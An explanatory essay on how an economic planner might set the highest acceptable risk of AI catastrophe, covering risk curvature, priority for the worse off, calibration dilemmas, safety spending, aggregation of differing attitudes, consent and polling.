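To separate aversion to risk from aversion to inequality, a planner needs a number for each. Economists who write about AI use three such numbers, often with the same formula. The first is how fast extra consumption loses value to a person, the second is how fast extra years of life do, and the third is how much more a benefit counts when it goes to someone worse off. Evidence about people's choices gives rough values for the first two. The third depends on moral judgement, and a tiny change in that judgement can cut the highest acceptable risk in the standard case from 79% to about 3%. People also disagree about risk, so the planner has to decide whose attitude to use.

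### Three numbers and where they come from

| Number | Main evidence | Typical values |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature over consumption | How people save, spend and work | 1 to 3 |
| Curvature over life-years | Hypothetical choices between lifespans | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| Priority for the worse off (η) | Moral judgements about sharing | No agreed range |

Someone with a curvature of 1 over consumption would accept an even chance of doubling their consumption or losing up to half of it. At 2 they would risk losing up to a third, and at 3 about a quarter. To support using values from 0.7 to 2, Growiec and Prettner cite studies by three economists, none of which involved a risk of death. Robert Hall found that people hardly postpone spending when interest rates rise, which in the standard formula implies a curvature of 10 or more, well above their range. Fatih Guvenen argued that wealthy shareholders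 respond much more strongly than everyone else. Raj Chetty estimated a curvature of about 1 from how much people work when their pay changes.

For life-years, a researcher can ask people to imagine a gamble with an even chance of 40 more years or immediate death, then ask how many certain years would be just as good. An answer of 20 implies no curvature, and an answer of 15.7 implies a γ of 0.26. Bostrom takes his values of γ from studies that fitted curves to people's valuations of different lifespans. In one of them, by Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues, a power curve like the one he uses predicted choices best.

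These estimates are less secure than they look. An answer of 15.7 years also fits a person who values every year equally but weights risks in Buchak's way, with *k* at 1.35. Bostrom also applies γ to years that he has already discounted at 3%. If people value a long life less than proportionally partly because its later years are far away, he counts the same impatience twice. The acceptable-risk threshold also depends on the choice of curve. In the standard case, it is 93% for the power curve and 77% for an exponential curve with the same relative curvature at 40 years.

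Choosing the ethical number η requires a different kind of question. Suppose we can transfer well-being from one person to another who is half as well off, but some of it is lost on the way. A planner with η = 0.5 would accept losing up to 29% of the amount transferred. The limit rises to 50% at η = 1 and 75% at η = 2. We can use surveys to find out where people would set the limit, but not where they ought to. Parfit thought that to decide how much priority to give, "we must simply use our judgement".

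None of the three numbers can replace another. We can't infer how a person would gamble with their life from their reluctance to gamble with their savings, and we can't infer from either how to weigh their interests against a stranger's. Surveys can also combine the numbers. Answers to questions about sharing life-years between patients, for example, reflect both the diminishing value of years and priority for the worse off. Suppose the answers imply a combined curvature of 0.63. If γ is 0.26, η is only 0.5, and the ex post threshold in the standard case is 73%. A planner who mistook the whole 0.63 for η and then applied γ as well would get a threshold of 62%.

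### Small judgements with large consequences

Judgements about small cases can commit a planner to extreme views about large ones. Nebel and Stefánsson (2022) prove this for prioritarian rules in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*. They adapt a result by the economist Matthew Rabin, who showed that if someone who maximises expected utility refuses modest gambles over small sums, they can be committed to refusing extremely favourable gambles over large ones.

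Suppose two people would each live to 100. We could give one an extra year, but the other would lose six months. A planner who cares about equality might refuse. Suppose the planner would refuse the same trade no matter what age the two would both live to, and let *g* be the concave function the planner applies to each life.

1. Refusing at 100 means that the year from 100 to 101 adds less to the score than the six months from 99.5 to 100.
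2. Refusing at 101 means that the year from 101 to 102 adds less than the six months from 100.5 to 101.
3. Because *g* is concave, those six months add at most half as much as the whole year from 100 to 101. The year from 101 to 102 is therefore worth less than half as much as the year before it.
4. The same reasoning applies to every later year, so their values shrink at least as fast as 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 2.

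All the years after 100 combined are therefore worth less than twice the last six months before 100, and so less than the year from 99 to 100. This planner would not take one year from a centenarian to give another centenarian a million more.

Nebel and Stefánsson show that refusing the small trade only when people are fairly badly off helps less than we might expect. Suppose the planner refuses to take nine months of life from one person to give another a year, but only when both would otherwise live to 100 or less. The planner must then prefer a world where everyone lives to 75 to one where half live to 55 and half live to the age of 1.67 million.

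Another reply is that numbers like these mean little because well-being has no natural unit. Nebel and Stefánsson respond with a version based on percentages, which applies to the Atkinson functions. In this version, each answer about a small trade gives a minimum value of η. The table applies those values to the ex post rule in the standard case, counting whole lives, for a person aged 33 who would otherwise live to 73.

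| Planner refuses to give one person 1% more life if an equally well-off person loses | Minimum η | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99% | 1.01 | 79% |
| 0.95% | 5.3 | 3.4% |
| 0.90% | 11 | 0.03% |
| 0.50% | 96 | practically zero |

For someone who would live to 73, the first two rows differ by about eleven days of life. Nobody has moral intuitions precise enough to choose between them, yet the acceptable risk is 23 times as large in one as in the other.

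The planner could accept the extreme conclusions. Adler points out that the Atkinson functions with the most extreme results put an upper limit on the moral value of a life, so some loss must outweigh any gain, however large. Nebel and Stefánsson reply that this does not make the conclusions reasonable, because the loss needed to outweigh an unlimited gain is so small. They also argue that the leading egalitarian rules, which give weight to inequality itself, avoid these particular results but face similar ones.

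The other option is to give up the judgement about small cases. Stefánsson (2021), in *Should welfare equality be a global priority?*, starts from a large case in which two generations would be equally well off unless the earlier one made a small sacrifice to benefit the later one. He expects most people to favour the sacrifice if the earlier generation would still live well. Prioritarians who agree must give up some apparently reasonable aversion to small inequalities.

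Starting from large cases seems better for the AI gamble, because its stakes are large. Suppose two people would each live to 73, and a planner would shorten one life to 53 to extend the other to 1,433. That planner has an η below about 3.2, and so would accept a catastrophe risk of at least 18% in the standard case. People will disagree about this trade too, but a difference of a few days won't change the result.

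### What people pay for safety

Observed choices provide a partial check on all this. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million per life that US agencies use when they set safety rules. Much of the evidence for such values comes from wages. If workers will accept an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death for another $1,000 a year, they are valuing a life at $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person (about $85,000).

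How much a country should spend also depends on whether the money works. Jones's rule for the share *s* of output to spend on reducing the risk is

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones suggests cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, which imply spending about 1.8% of output.

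Jones gets a higher figure from his full model. He assumes a one-off 1% risk at the end of ten years. Spending could remove up to half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, it is best to spend 15.8% of output a year for the ten years, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with ineffective spending. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

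The $10 million figure rules out some models, such as Growiec and Prettner's with a curvature of 1.5, in which a single year of life is worth more than $10 million. But it doesn't determine which curvature is right. Jones assumes a curvature of 2 and sets the value of being alive to match the $10 million, which he could also have done with another curvature. Workers' choices about risks of 1 in 10,000 are also weak evidence of how people would respond to a risk of 50%.

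Jones found in an earlier paper that people might accept large extinction risks in exchange for lower mortality, which can seem at odds with spending so much to avoid a 1% risk. He treats the two questions as complementary, since he assumes in the later paper that AI will be developed anyway. The two findings are compatible in the standard case. Someone with 40 years left loses 0.4 expected years to a 1% risk of death, worth $100,000 at $250,000 a year. If a successful launch would bring 1,400 years, each percentage point of risk at the launch takes away 14 expected years. Removing it is worth $3.5 million at the same value per year, or about $1.4 million if γ is 0.26. Longer lives therefore justify accepting a larger risk, and also paying more to reduce that risk first.

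### Choosing for people who disagree

Even perfect measurements would reveal a range of attitudes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept from continued AI development, and has put his own at 2%. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying such a limit to each new AI model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

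Buchak proposes that when we choose for people whose risk attitudes we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, and switch to a person's own attitude once we learn it. On this view, we need some reason to believe a person would accept a gamble before we take it for them, but we need no such reason to play safe. When we don't know people's tastes, by contrast, we could go with what most people like.

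In the standard case, the risk threshold for launching depends on how much caution counts as reasonable. It is 83% if the limit is *k* = 2 and 51% if the limit is *k* = 5. The rule protects cautious people but leaves everyone else worse off. At an 80% risk, someone who values all years equally loses 240 expected years if the planner refuses to launch. If the worst outcomes of holding back are worse than those of launching, assuming extreme caution can favour launching.

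A planner who knows people's attitudes must still combine them. Suppose a third of people have no curvature over life-years, a third have γ = 0.5 and a third have γ = 0.8. Deciding alone, each group would accept risks of up to 97%, 83% and 51%, respectively.

| How the planner combines their attitudes | Acceptable-risk threshold |
|---|---|
| All three groups must agree | 51% |
| Majority vote | 83% |
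| Add utilities, with 1,400 years worth the same to everyone | 77% |
| Add utilities, with one more year worth the same to everyone who has 40 | 86% |
| Add utilities, with 40 years worth the same to everyone | 93% |

The last three rows all fit Harsanyi's theorem, which implies that society should add up people's utilities but does not specify how to compare one person's utility with another's. We can't infer the comparison from people's choices between gambles, because multiplying all of someone's utilities by ten would leave their choices unchanged.

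On a "risk-prioritarian" reading of the theorem, how to scale each person's utility function is a moral choice. Utility is distinct from well-being, and a person's utility function describes how much their well-being should count at each level. Ordinary prioritarians apply the same curve to everyone, but here each person's attitude to risk determines their curve. One proposal sets the scales so that a small benefit counts equally for cautious and risk-neutral people who are moderately badly off. Below that level, benefits to cautious people count more.

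If that level is 40 remaining years, the fourth row of the table applies. Immediate death then counts five times as much for someone with γ = 0.8 as for someone with no curvature, although both lose 40 years. Most people would find this objectionable, especially in choices that involve no risk.

The defence of this view rests on what people would agree to in advance. For example, a cautious person and a risk-seeking person might face one of two situations. In the bad one, both are badly off and only one can be helped. In the good one, both are well off and only one can receive a bonus. If the two situations are equally likely, both people would prefer a policy of helping the cautious person in the bad situation and giving the bonus to the risk-seeker in the good one. That policy protects the cautious person from the worst outcome and gives the risk-seeker a better chance of the best. But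 if bad situations were much more common than good ones, the risk-seeker could reasonably object.

### When a few people decide

In practice, society may never combine these attitudes. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to decide whether to deploy the most powerful systems. They think these people seem unusually willing to take existential risks, and may also feel forced to by competition. Humanity would then act as if it were much less cautious than the average person. In their model, a curvature of 1 instead of 1.5 makes a far larger risk of extinction acceptable, and they suggest that the lower value partly reflects the risk attitudes of the people who will decide. Using those people's attitudes may help predict the decision, but it doesn't justify it.

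Growiec and Prettner's evidence about these leaders is thin. They note that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned risks of about 10–25% while continuing to develop AI. In the standard case, even a very cautious person with *k* = 10 would accept a risk of nearly 30%. The leaders could therefore be acting more on high hopes for longer lives, or a belief that competitors would go ahead anyway, than on an unusual taste for risk. If they expected AI to bring only wealth, the same choices would suggest much less caution than economists usually assume.

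Growiec and Prettner also doubt that an individual's attitude to death is the right guide to extinction. A family or a species can survive many separate deaths because people have children, but not everyone dying at once. Evolution may therefore have favoured more caution about shared risks than about individual ones. This might explain why people feel differently about the two, but a planner shouldn't necessarily adopt the attitudes evolution favoured.

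### Consent to the gamble and to the delay

Häggström thinks the question of who decides comes before the calculation. He imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers first, but Häggström argues that AI companies have not asked the rest of humanity.

Häggström doesn't think medicine's rule of informed consent can apply unchanged. If everyone on Earth had to agree, any one person could veto the launch, and the same rule would have blocked much of the technology that made people richer. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that anything weaker is not informed consent, because individuals can't opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks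 for the agreement of at least "a solid majority of the world's population" and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

Supporters of an early launch can reply that a delay would also be imposed on people without their consent. Bostrom stresses that life without superintelligence is not safe either. Many of those who would die during a ten-year pause might have preferred the risk of an early launch.

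Bostrom's own comparison with surgery weakens this reply. A surgeon may not operate on someone who refuses, even if the disease will certainly kill them. But the comparison doesn't justify giving opponents a veto, since one patient's refusal is no reason to deny surgery to another. With AI, however, everyone gets the operation or nobody does. Whatever society chooses, it will impose a risk of death on people who wanted the other option. A simple majority vote treats the two groups equally, while requiring a larger majority to launch gives extra protection to those who would rather wait. We need a separate reason for that protection, such as the fact that society can reverse a delay but not an extinction.

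### What opinion polls measure

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) gives some idea of how Americans might vote. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. About half gave the same importance to promoting innovation.

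These answers don't measure risk aversion, because the question about pace didn't specify the chance of catastrophe or what success would bring. Suppose one person values every year equally and thinks a launch has a 50% chance of catastrophe and would otherwise give people 60 more years. They expect 30 years with a launch and 40 without, so they oppose it. A second person is more averse to risk (γ = 0.5) and accepts the same odds, but supports the launch because they expect success to bring 1,400 years.

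People may also object to the pace of AI because of jobs or the environment. Someone with no aversion to risk could want slower development because they think safety research needs more time. Bostrom likewise warns that stated preferences about timing may reflect different beliefs about the danger and the benefits, or concern for grandchildren and future generations.

The poll is better evidence about consent. Only about a third of US adults were content with the current pace of AI development or wanted it faster, far from the solid majority that Häggström asks for. But the United States has only about 4% of the world's population, and the question was about that pace, not about whether to launch superintelligence.

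To measure risk aversion, a survey would have to state the odds and the lifespans and ask people to choose. Häggström doubts this would work. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would find the question bizarre and not give a number. Those who did answer might be sensitive to the wording, as people were in Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment.
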